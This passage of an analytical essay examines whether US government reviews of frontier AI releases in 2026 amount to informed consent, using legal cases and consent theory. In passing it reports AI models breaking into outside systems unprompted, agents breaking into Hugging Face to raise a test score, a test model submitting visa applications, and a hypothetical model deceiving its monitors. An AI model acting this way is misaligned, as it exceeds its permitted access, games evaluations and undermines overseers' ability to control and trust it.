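While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that officials wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, which were worried about how the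 model could be misused. According to Stan, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June and described the arrangement more mildly in public. It said that it had shown officials the model's capabilities, that it was limiting the launch at their request, and that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". That wording could mean that officials only received a list of partners, without approving each one. In his remarks to staff, Altman described something much closer to a licence, and he was presumably trying to explain the delay accurately.

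On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. Officials had seen the model before its release, asked for a restriction and later agreed to lift it. They had intervened on Fable 5 only after its release, because of information from Amazon. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

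### The withheld framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Only the hacking benchmark and the threshold had to be classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official as saying that just because the rest was unclassified did not mean that officials were "going to broadcast" it to everyone.

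Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, so the companies under review knew more about the rules than the public did. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms joined a meeting about the framework in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

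One limit did become public. The White House told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a security conference that he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the events of June, when Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a review before release matters more for these models than for any others.

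The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in August that "we want access to all the models", but did not name the companies taking part. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes the agency as a key player in the programme.

### The White House accord

By late September, developers had disclosed a series of incidents in which their models broke into outside systems. Officials therefore knew that a model could misbehave without any hacker directing it, a danger the June order barely addressed. They responded with a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed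 in May to let CAISI test its models, was not among the six companies.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to keep it from hacking other systems.
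- **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord goes further than the June order by including training and alignment, but it gives the government no role in any of the four layers. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

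Sacks's phrase would be strange if the government had authorized the models and so shared responsibility for them. Trump's officials had spent the summer deciding who could use two companies' models, but in September the president presented safety as the companies' responsibility.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The SI Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. It then had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle frontier AI. It agreed to commission a report on risk from the president's science advisers, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". Trump had promised that the force would also consult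 consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

That week the task force's four leaders also warned AI companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the four, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The leaders' warning covered how companies behave after an incident, and they did not name any ability or kind of training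 that they would refuse to allow.

On 3 December the White House published dates for the accord's promises, which originally had none. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary. There is also no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on 31 December, release a new model in January and still be on schedule.

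### Rejected models

Three days after the White House published those dates, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, in a process that is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not know why officials kept it hidden, but he thought the approach was smart.

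This is the best evidence that the reviews of June and July became a regular practice, but it comes from a single report. VandeHei does not name the models, the dates or the legal power that officials used. "Pulled back" may refer to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already public knowledge. "Rejected" is more informative because it suggests that a company offered a model, officials turned it down, and the company complied. Officials may have threatened export controls or just asked.

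### The case for calling this permission

Lutnick's announcement fits the definition of permission almost perfectly, since an official with power over Fable 5 examined and publicly approved it. The broad launch of GPT-5.6 fits too, although the government never published a decision. Both cases also involve the positive act that English land law requires for permission.

The other models are harder to classify because most have no known act of approval. VandeHei's report helps here. If the NSA examines a model and lets it through after turning others away, its silence looks less like neglect and more like permission, even if it never tells the developer so.

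The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion from the public steps. It argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, but that together they make the framework "voluntary" in name only. It says the president now controls the standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The think tank often criticizes Trump, and it mainly fears that he could use this power to reward friends and punish enemies. But its case rests largely on statements by OpenAI and Altman, who had no reason to exaggerate the government's influence over their own product.

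The think tank goes further than the evidence when it describes the administration as punishing companies that do not comply, with Anthropic as the example. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court for months, so OpenAI had good reason to be nervous. But the known trigger for the export controls was Amazon's report, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic had refused a request to hold back Fable 5. The think tank also accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

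### The case against

Companies take part in the framework voluntarily, as its defenders can point out, but the government can still permit the models they submit. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, find no penalties in the order for staying out, though they expect that a company that declines may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Permission depends on what the government does. If a tenant chooses to show his landlord each new cylinder and she tells him it's fine, she has permitted it, although he never had to ask. The defenders' reply works only for models that companies do not submit, because officials may never have considered those.

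A more serious difficulty is that the threshold and the framework are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed a demanding test, passed an easy one, or fell below the level that interests the NSA. A secret approval is still an approval, but its meaning depends on what the officials examined. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, even the public case of Fable 5 does not show a consistent standard.

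The reviews also centred on cybersecurity. The June order provides only for tests of hacking. The Commerce Department acted because of a jailbreak that exposed software flaws, and the offices that asked OpenAI to wait were worried about cybersecurity. An official who clears a model on those grounds has not decided whether it might escape its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen. NSA staff may have looked at those dangers in private, and CAISI's work may cover some of them. But the task force did not ask the science advisers for a report on biosecurity and model control until October, months after the government had approved Fable 5.

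Finally, the framework is built around release. The access period in the June order counts back from the day a model goes to trusted partners, so, like CAISI's testing, it can miss months of internal use. But VandeHei's report shows that the NSA sees some models earlier, and the administration asked companies to pause encryption research inside their labs. Those are the only known cases in 2026 in which officials tried to limit what companies did with a model before release.

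Members of Congress criticised the administration's strategy in August as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*), and several senators wrote to ask what the framework contained. A bipartisan draft in June would have created a federal framework for AI and temporarily overridden some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Members later introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the president's power over them. Anthropic has also asked for binding rules, with a "durable, transparent process" for government involvement in releases. These calls for new rules suggest that few of the people making them think a proper licensing system already exists.

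### What officials have permitted

The government has moved away from leaving developers alone, but only for part of what they do.

| Activity | What US officials did in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department restricted both models, then lifted the controls | Permission |
| Releasing GPT-5.6 | White House offices asked for a limited preview; the administration later agreed to a broad launch | Permission |
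| Releasing other models that officials examined | The NSA reviewed models in secret, and the administration turned some away | Probably permission, for an unknown number of models |
| Releasing open-weight models | The White House left them out of the testing programme and promoted them | Encouragement, with no known decision on any one model |
| Using models internally | The NSA examined some unreleased models; officials asked for a pause in encryption research | Mostly left alone |
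| Training new models | Companies promised to monitor themselves | Left alone |

The permission is also limited to the risks that officials considered. On the public evidence, they accepted that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would somewhat increase the danger of cyberattacks, and they judged the remaining danger acceptable once the safeguards were in place. They did not thereby agree to whatever else the developers are building, which includes most of the unreleased models that frighten the developers' own staff.

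The decisions came from a small part of the executive branch. Lutnick approved Fable 5, two White House offices handled the request to OpenAI, and the NSA's director controls the threshold. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as a central figure throughout, and says power over AI within the White House is somewhat informal and shifts quickly. Congress did not vote for a system of approvals, and the president has dismissed the risk of extinction. No one in his administration has announced that they weighed the danger of losing control of these models and decided to accept it.

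## How much must a government know for its permission to count as informed?

When the Commerce Department approved Fable 5 in June 2026, officials had studied one way to bypass its safeguards and Anthropic's fix for it. They could not have known everything about the model, because Anthropic didn't either. If informed permission required complete knowledge, nobody would have given it. Medical ethicists have had to work out how much a patient needs to know, and American judges have had to work out a similar question for the agencies that approve helicopters and drugs.

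### From patients to institutions

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp discuss five elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, competence and authorization. Suppose a surgeon offers to remove a patient's gallbladder. He tells her what could go wrong, and she understands him. Nobody forces or tricks her into agreeing, and she is capable of making the decision. She then tells him to go ahead.

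Faden and Beauchamp give the elements different weight. Disclosure is usually a means to understanding, so a patient who is herself a surgeon may not need to hear much. Her understanding must be substantial, but it can be well short of complete. Authorizing the operation also means taking responsibility for the decision, not just giving in to it.

This differs from consent that merely satisfies a hospital's rules. A patient can sign a valid form without understanding it, and a fifteen-year-old who understands everything may still lack the legal power to agree. Similarly, an official can legally approve a model she knows almost nothing about.

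A surgeon knows whom to inform, but a company has to choose a government office, which may not be the one that decides. Another government can also prevent the company from sharing what it knows. In spring 2026, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed American permission to share its Mythos model, according to a CNBC report cited by PPC Land (2026). The Commission had an agreement on access by 1 June, almost two months after Anthropic announced the model.

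It is also hard to say when an institution understands something. American courts sometimes determine what a company knows by adding together what its employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. This approach stops a company from avoiding liability by dividing knowledge among its employees, but it doesn't show that anyone made a decision with all the facts in mind. If a government scientist knows that a model deceives its monitors, but the official who approves it has never heard this, the government knows only in this collective sense. The permission is informed only if the official understands the problem or relies on advice from someone who does.

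Faden and Beauchamp hold that persuasion leaves a choice voluntary, while coercion and manipulation do not. A lobbyist who argues openly for a model's release leaves officials free to refuse, but a company that manipulates them with misleading test results does not. Fear of falling behind China puts officials under pressure, but they can still consent, just as a patient with an inflamed gallbladder can still consent to surgery.

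For an institution, competence includes both technical skill and legal power. The UK AISI has only technical skill, so it can give advice but not permission.

### What a military supplier must reveal

David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter copilot, survived the impact when his helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach in April 1983, but he could not get out and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. He sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and a jury awarded him $725,000.

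In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices held that a supplier of military equipment can escape liability for a dangerous design if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

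The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Sikorsky had met them.

Justice Scalia explained for the majority that the conditions on specifications ensure that a government officer considered the feature in question. If an officer orders helicopters from stock by model number, and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has made no decision about hatches. The warning condition is there because suppliers would otherwise have an incentive to hide dangers, since revealing one might lose them the contract and keeping quiet would lose them nothing.

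A stricter rival version of the rule would have required a contractor that took a real part in the design to warn the government in time and point out the alternatives it reasonably knew of. The government would then have had to clearly authorize the dangerous design anyway. The majority thought this might be a perfectly reasonable rule for accidents in general but would discourage contractors from helping with design.

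Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that the government's approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an officer who had never noticed the defect. He also pointed out that a contractor could use the defence even for a blatant defect, as long as the contractor had missed it too. This is a serious weakness in *Boyle* as a standard for informed permission, because the warning condition requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it knows about, and a supplier can meet it without looking for any.

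### What a drug regulator must have seen

The Supreme Court demanded more of drug companies in *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019). Merck's drug Fosamax treats osteoporosis by slowing the breakdown of old bone. This may also keep tiny cracks from healing, until the thigh bone breaks under little force. Merck's scientists worried about this as early as 1990, and the company raised it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the agency approved the drug in 1995, but the label did not mention it.

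Doctors then began reporting these fractures, and one told Merck that hospital staff had started calling them the "Fosamax Fracture". In 2008 Merck asked the FDA for permission to add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA agreed to list thigh fractures among the drug's adverse reactions but rejected the longer warning, because stress fractures might not be clearly related to the unusual breaks doctors were reporting. A full warning appeared only in 2011. More than 500 patients sued over fractures suffered between 1999 and 2010, and Merck replied that the FDA would not have let it warn them.

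The Court held that a company can use this defence only if it "fully informed" the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA answered that it would not approve it, so general awareness is not enough. The Court recalled an earlier case, *Wyeth v. Levine*, in which a patient developed gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The manufacturer lost partly because it had never given the FDA an analysis of the specific danger of injecting the drug straight into a vein. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's general warning to investors would not have informed a regulator about a particular model.

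Justice Alito, joined by two colleagues, read the Fosamax history differently, writing that the FDA had known about the issue for years, had studied the evidence and had told patients to keep taking the drug. In his view, a regulator that has the evidence and does not change the label has decided that no change is justified. The FDA took the same position in the case.

The Supreme Court gave the lower courts what SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2019) called a limited measure of clarity and left them to apply its test. According to Merck (2025), in its second petition to the justices, the trial court found that the company had satisfied both parts. The appeals court ruled against Merck again because the FDA's rejection letter was ambiguous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025), and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to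 step in. Merck lost because the regulator's answer was unclear, even though one court had found the regulator fully informed. A developer that relied on an unpublished review of its model would have an even less clear answer to show.

Neither ruling would directly protect an AI company that sells a model to the public. *Boyle* concerns equipment that the government orders, and *Albrecht* concerns drug labels. The justices in *Albrecht* also said that an agency's action can override state law only if Congress authorized the agency to take it, which would be a problem for anyone relying on a voluntary review. Still, *Albrecht* is the closer comparison in one respect. Drug companies remain responsible for their labels for as long as they sell the drug, because new evidence emerges after approval. People also discover new abilities and jailbreaks in AI models after release, so a permission that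 was well informed when the government gave it may be badly informed six months later.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change. The group left MCAS out of its 2017 report, and airlines' manuals did not mention it either.

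Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, according to the families' petition (Clifford Law Offices, 2025). On both flights, MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down soon after take-off.

In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. The department also acknowledged that other Boeing employees had told FAA staff who judged whether the plane was airworthy about the wider use of MCAS. The agency therefore had the information, but it hadn't reached the training group.

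The missing fact almost certainly mattered to the decision on training. When the FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020, it required pilots to practise in a simulator. It is less certain that the FAA would have refused to approve the plane in 2017 if it had known. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, the agency knew that MCAS had probably played a part. In December 2018, an internal analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA had warned pilots what to do if the system misfired, and it let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix. This second permission was a terrible mistake, even though it was much better informed than the 2017 approval.

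The criminal case ended without a conviction. The Justice Department had charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed on 29 May 2025 not to prosecute. In return, Boeing would pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety measures (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A judge dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). According to the families' lawyer, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judge thought the agreement was against the public interest but found no legal basis for blocking it. The Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected the families' challenge on 31 March and refused in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). A jury had acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud in 2022.

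Civil claims continued, and in August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Boeing had already accepted liability for that crash, so the trial did not test whether the FAA's approval could have protected the company.

### When a hidden test result matters

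A numerical example can show why some missing facts undermine a permission and others do not. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a company release a model. The release would bring benefits worth 20, but if the model is dangerous, it would also cause a disaster with a loss of 1,000. The regulator puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 1 percent, so the expected loss is 10. She permits the release because 10 is less than 20.

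But the company has run a private test, which a dangerous model fails with probability 0.6 and a safe model fails with probability 0.1. Among 1,000 models like this one, 10 would be dangerous. Six of those would fail, along with 99 of the 990 safe ones. Dangerous models would therefore make up 6 of the 105 that fail, or 5.7 percent, and 4 of the 895 that pass, or 0.45 percent.

| What the regulator knows | Chance of disaster | Expected loss | If the benefit is 20 | If the benefit is 100 |
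|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the test | 1% | 10 | Permit | Permit |
| The model failed | 5.7% | 57 | Refuse | Permit |
| The model passed | 0.45% | 4.5 | Permit | Permit |

With a benefit of 20, the regulator would have refused if she had known about the failure, even though about 94 percent of the models that fail are safe. She gave permission only because the company stayed silent, so the company cannot fairly claim that she accepted the risk.

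If the model passed, the regulator still didn't know the result, but learning it would only have confirmed her decision. With a benefit of 100, she would have permitted the release even if she had known the model failed. The company may still have broken a disclosure law by hiding the failure, and she has good reason to trust it less, but the secret did not lead her to permit something she would have refused. In this example, a hidden failure undermines the permission only when the benefit lies between 10 and 57. Information asymmetry therefore undermines a permission only when knowing the hidden fact would have changed the decision.

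A company should apply this test to all its secrets together, not one at a time. Suppose the benefit is 100 and the model has failed two independent tests, each as accurate as the first. The chance of disaster is then about 27 percent and the expected loss is 267, so the regulator would refuse. She would still have given permission if she had known of only one failure, so the company could argue about each failure that hiding it made no difference. Officials who had not heard about most of the incidents under investigation in September 2026 may have been in this position. The full record could have changed policy even if each incident alone looked too small to affect it.

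Officials do not have such precise figures. Nobody has measured how often dangerous models fail a given test, and it is hard to quantify how bad human extinction would be. But officials' actions can sometimes show that a fact mattered to their decision. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 as soon as it learned of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, so any earlier acceptance of the model's release had depended on not knowing about the jailbreak.

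### Whose decision would have changed?

An official who is certain that there is no danger poses a problem for this standard. If she starts with a probability of zero, a failed safety test leaves it at zero, and so does any other evidence short of proof. No test result is then decision-relevant to her, so her permission would count as informed however much the company hid. President Trump's remark that the end of humanity was among the "things that won't happen" would, taken literally, make him such an official for the risk of extinction.

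British medical law avoids this problem by tying disclosure to what would matter to the patient. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, gave birth in Scotland in 1999. Her doctor did not tell her that women like her had a 9 to 10 percent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, because the doctor thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Her son was born with severe disabilities. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. The same duty applies if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that the particular patient would probably do so.

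If the same rule applied to governments, a company would have to tell a regulator whatever a reasonable official would want to know, and anything else this regulator is known to care about. The company could not justify withholding that information by saying that the regulator never listens.

This standard also has a weakness, since companies and campaigners will disagree about what a reasonable official would do. It works better for disagreements about evidence than for disagreements about values. Two sensible officials might put the benefit of a model at 20 and at 100 because they disagree about how much an American lead over China is worth. Elections exist partly to settle disagreements of that kind. But an official who would keep her estimate of the chance of disaster at zero after any number of failed tests is ignoring the evidence, and a company should not be able to count her permission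 as informed.

### Choosing not to know

Officials may also lack a fact because they have arranged not to learn it. In the leading American case on this, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryer.

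In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, full text on FindLaw), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against Pentalpha. It held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. Someone who knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and ignores it is only reckless, and someone who should have known of the risk but didn't is only negligent. The Court judged Pentalpha's conduct worse than either, because it could think of no reason for the company not to inform its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

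Critics could accuse the Trump administration of something similar. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model had performed in safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reporting, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, along with dozens of other Biden policies.

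The old order's reporting rule was narrower than the requirement for safety tests before release that PPC Land describes. It gave officials test results but did not let them forbid a release. Revoking it therefore mainly reduced what the government would learn, which is why the accusation of wilful blindness is worth taking seriously.

The repeal was certainly deliberate, but the other half of the test, believing the fact highly probable, is harder to meet. If the fact is that frontier AI will cause a catastrophe, there is no evidence that Trump thought it highly probable. Even many people who fear a catastrophe put the chance well below one half. A critic could instead choose a more modest fact, that companies held safety results the government would want to see. Any official who thought about it would have believed that companies had such results.

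The critic would then have to show that officials revoked the order to avoid seeing those results, but they had other motives. According to PPC Land, the administration called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they amounted to unnecessary control over AI development. Trump had promised to repeal the order during his campaign, and it covered much more than reporting. His administration also kept the government's testing centre and set up a voluntary review of new models in June 2026, which officials determined not to know about dangerous models would not usually do. The repeal looks more like recklessness than wilful blindness, and even the charge of recklessness requires an argument that the risk was substantial and unjustified in January 2025.

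Suppose, though, that the critic found a memo in which officials said they wanted the order gone so that they could later deny knowing about the dangers. The memo would be good evidence for blaming them, but it would not show that they had consented to whatever the reports would have contained.

Courts treat wilfully blind people as if they knew because the guilty could otherwise benefit from their own ignorance. A developer that used this rule to prove a government's consent would reverse its purpose, since the developer had the test results all along and would gain from pretending that officials had seen them. If the landlord shuts her eyes whenever she passes the metalworker's door, the families upstairs may blame her as much as if she had seen the leaking valve. But the metalworker, who knew about the valve, still cannot say that she agreed to it.

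Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and objected to treating it as knowledge even to hold someone liable. He argued that a person can think a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as guilty as those who know, since their guilt may depend on why they chose not to look. His colleagues disagreed about liability, but his point about knowledge is stronger for consent, which depends on what someone actually understood and agreed to.

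### Accepting an unknown risk

A defender of the developers can reasonably reply that people knowingly accept unknown risks all the time. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug agree to take something whose effects nobody can predict. American research rules require consent forms, where appropriate, to warn of risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Volunteers who read that warning and sign have given informed consent, even though nobody knows the odds. On this view, the Bletchley signatories did much the same when they admitted the gap in their knowledge and let development continue.

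Turning down information can even be sensible. In the worked example with a benefit of 20, learning the test result helps the regulator only when the model fails, which happens 10.5 percent of the time. She then avoids an expected loss of 57 and gives up a benefit of 20, a gain of about 37. The expected value of learning the result is therefore 10.5 percent of 37, or about 3.9. If getting the result would cost 5, she is better off deciding without it. Her permission is no less informed as a result, because she knows what she has chosen not to find out and roughly how much it might matter.

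The reply is correct in principle, so permission can be informed even though AI risk is difficult to measure. But a drug-trial volunteer who accepts unforeseeable side effects has not accepted one that the company saw in its own animal studies and did not disclose. Similarly, a government that accepts risks neither it nor the developer understands has not accepted a risk that the developer found in a failed test and did not disclose.

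A government could go further and waive its right to hear what companies do know, as some patients ask their surgeon to spare them the details. The repeal of the reporting rule might be such a waiver, but only if officials understood that they were giving up facts about catastrophic risk and accepted the danger of deciding without them. In public they cited the burden on companies, so they may well have thought they were only removing paperwork. Learning the facts would also have been easier than in many such choices, because the largest developers were already testing their models and the government was mainly asking for the results.

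A government's acceptance of an unknown risk also lasts only until the risk becomes known. The research rules provide for telling volunteers about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue, so that they can leave the trial. In November 2023 nobody could have told the governments at Bletchley Park that AI agents would break into Hugging Face to improve a test score. By July 2026 OpenAI knew that they had. The signatories' acceptance in 2023 cannot cover that attack, and a government that wants to keep accepting the risk has to decide again, knowing the new facts.

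## When does a knowing failure to object count as consent?

A government that has heard about the attack on Hugging Face and still lets AI development continue is informed on that point, but it may not have agreed to anything. To show that it has, the argument relies on its fourth premise, that knowing inaction counts as consent. Philosophers have disagreed since the seventeenth century about whether consent can be inferred this way, but they were mostly asking why citizens should obey governments, not whether a government had consented to something.

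### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

Hardly anyone has ever promised to obey a government. This was a problem for the English philosopher John Locke, who held in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent could bring them under a government's authority. He answered that people can consent tacitly by what they do. In Locke's view, a man who owns land in a country agrees to obey its laws, and so does one who lodges there for a week or simply travels on the highway. Tacit consent binds a man only while he owns the land or uses the road, and he can join another country once he has sold his land, but an express promise binds him permanently.

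By the same reasoning, a government that taxes AI companies and uses their models might have accepted the dangers along with the benefits. But it could withdraw its acceptance by giving up the benefits, so a developer could not treat that acceptance as settled.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that we can infer consent only where a man believes "the matter depends on his choice". A poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the ocean and drowning. He thought the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who learns about a country's laws and then settles there.

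Unlike the United States, most governments could not stop a training run in California, which puts them in the sleeper's position. President Trump boasted in September 2026 of "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies, so he evidently believed that the matter depended on his choice. Hume's objection therefore doesn't apply to him, but that doesn't show that he consented.

### The board meeting

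The political philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives an example of silence that really is consent. At the end of a board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and that everyone must attend. "Any objections?" he asks. Nobody speaks, so they have all agreed to come on Tuesday. Their silence counts because the situation meets five conditions:

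1. Consent is clearly in question, and the silent people know it.
2. They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how.
3. They can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting will not cost them dearly.

Silence would not count as consent if Jones accepted objections only from people who could do a perfect back handspring, or if he were the local magistrate and jailed anyone who objected. Nervousness about speaking to him would not, alone, prevent silence from counting as consent.

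No AI company is known to have asked a government a question like Jones's about its whole enterprise. Companies have warned investors of catastrophe and published risk reports, but none has publicly told a government that it plans to train a particular model, that the model carries a particular danger, and that it will treat silence as agreement. A developer that notifies the European Commission of a large training run comes closest, but it is reporting computing power, and the AI Act does not treat the Commission's silence as approval. Before the broad launch of GPT-5.6, by contrast, OpenAI showed officials the model and held back the launch at their request, so both sides knew that officials were expected to answer.

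The June executive order also created something like a period for objecting, since officials can have a covered model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. There is no such period before training. The chance to object also doesn't clearly end after those 30 days, because the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its launch and could do the same to any model that a company still controls. Open-weight models have an obvious last moment for objecting, just before anyone can download them, but the White House left them out of the programme.

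Some parts of government can object more easily than others. The Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter. A member of Congress who wants to stop a model has a much harder task, because they have to get a bill through both chambers and past the president, or find two-thirds majorities to override a veto. Objecting could also have consequences for competition with China, which need separate treatment.

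### Approval is not consent

Simmons would say that inferring a government's consent to frontier AI from its enthusiasm, as people often do, confuses an attitude with an act. Someone can approve of a government without ever having consented to it, or hate it after having consented. Trump's promise at the United Nations to encourage AI is good evidence of his attitude, but that attitude does not release anyone from a duty.

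Simmons also separates acts that express consent from acts that only "imply" it. An act may imply consent by showing that someone would have agreed if asked, or by making no sense unless they were ready to agree. It may also bind them as if they had agreed, as joining a baseball game binds a player to accept the umpire's decisions. Simmons thinks Locke's traveller is like the baseball player. If the traveller owes the government anything for using its roads, he owes it out of fairness or gratitude.

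This describes much of what governments do about AI. When the NSA asks for access to every model, it takes a benefit that only a working AI industry can provide. In fairness, it may then owe the companies something, such as reasonable notice before it shuts a product down, but it would be strange if it also owed it to them to accept a catastrophe.

Joseph Raz, another philosopher of law and politics, proposed a definition of consent that does not require the person to want to take on an obligation. Someone who enters a park after reading a notice that visitors must keep certain rules can consent to them even if she only wants to enjoy the grass. According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz defines consent as an act or omission by someone who believes that it will change what another person may or must do, that it will do so because of that belief, and that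 observers will understand it this way. An official could therefore consent without wishing to release a developer from any obligation, but she would have to believe that her silence was doing so. There is little sign that officials believe this. When the companies signed the White House accord, Trump's adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility".

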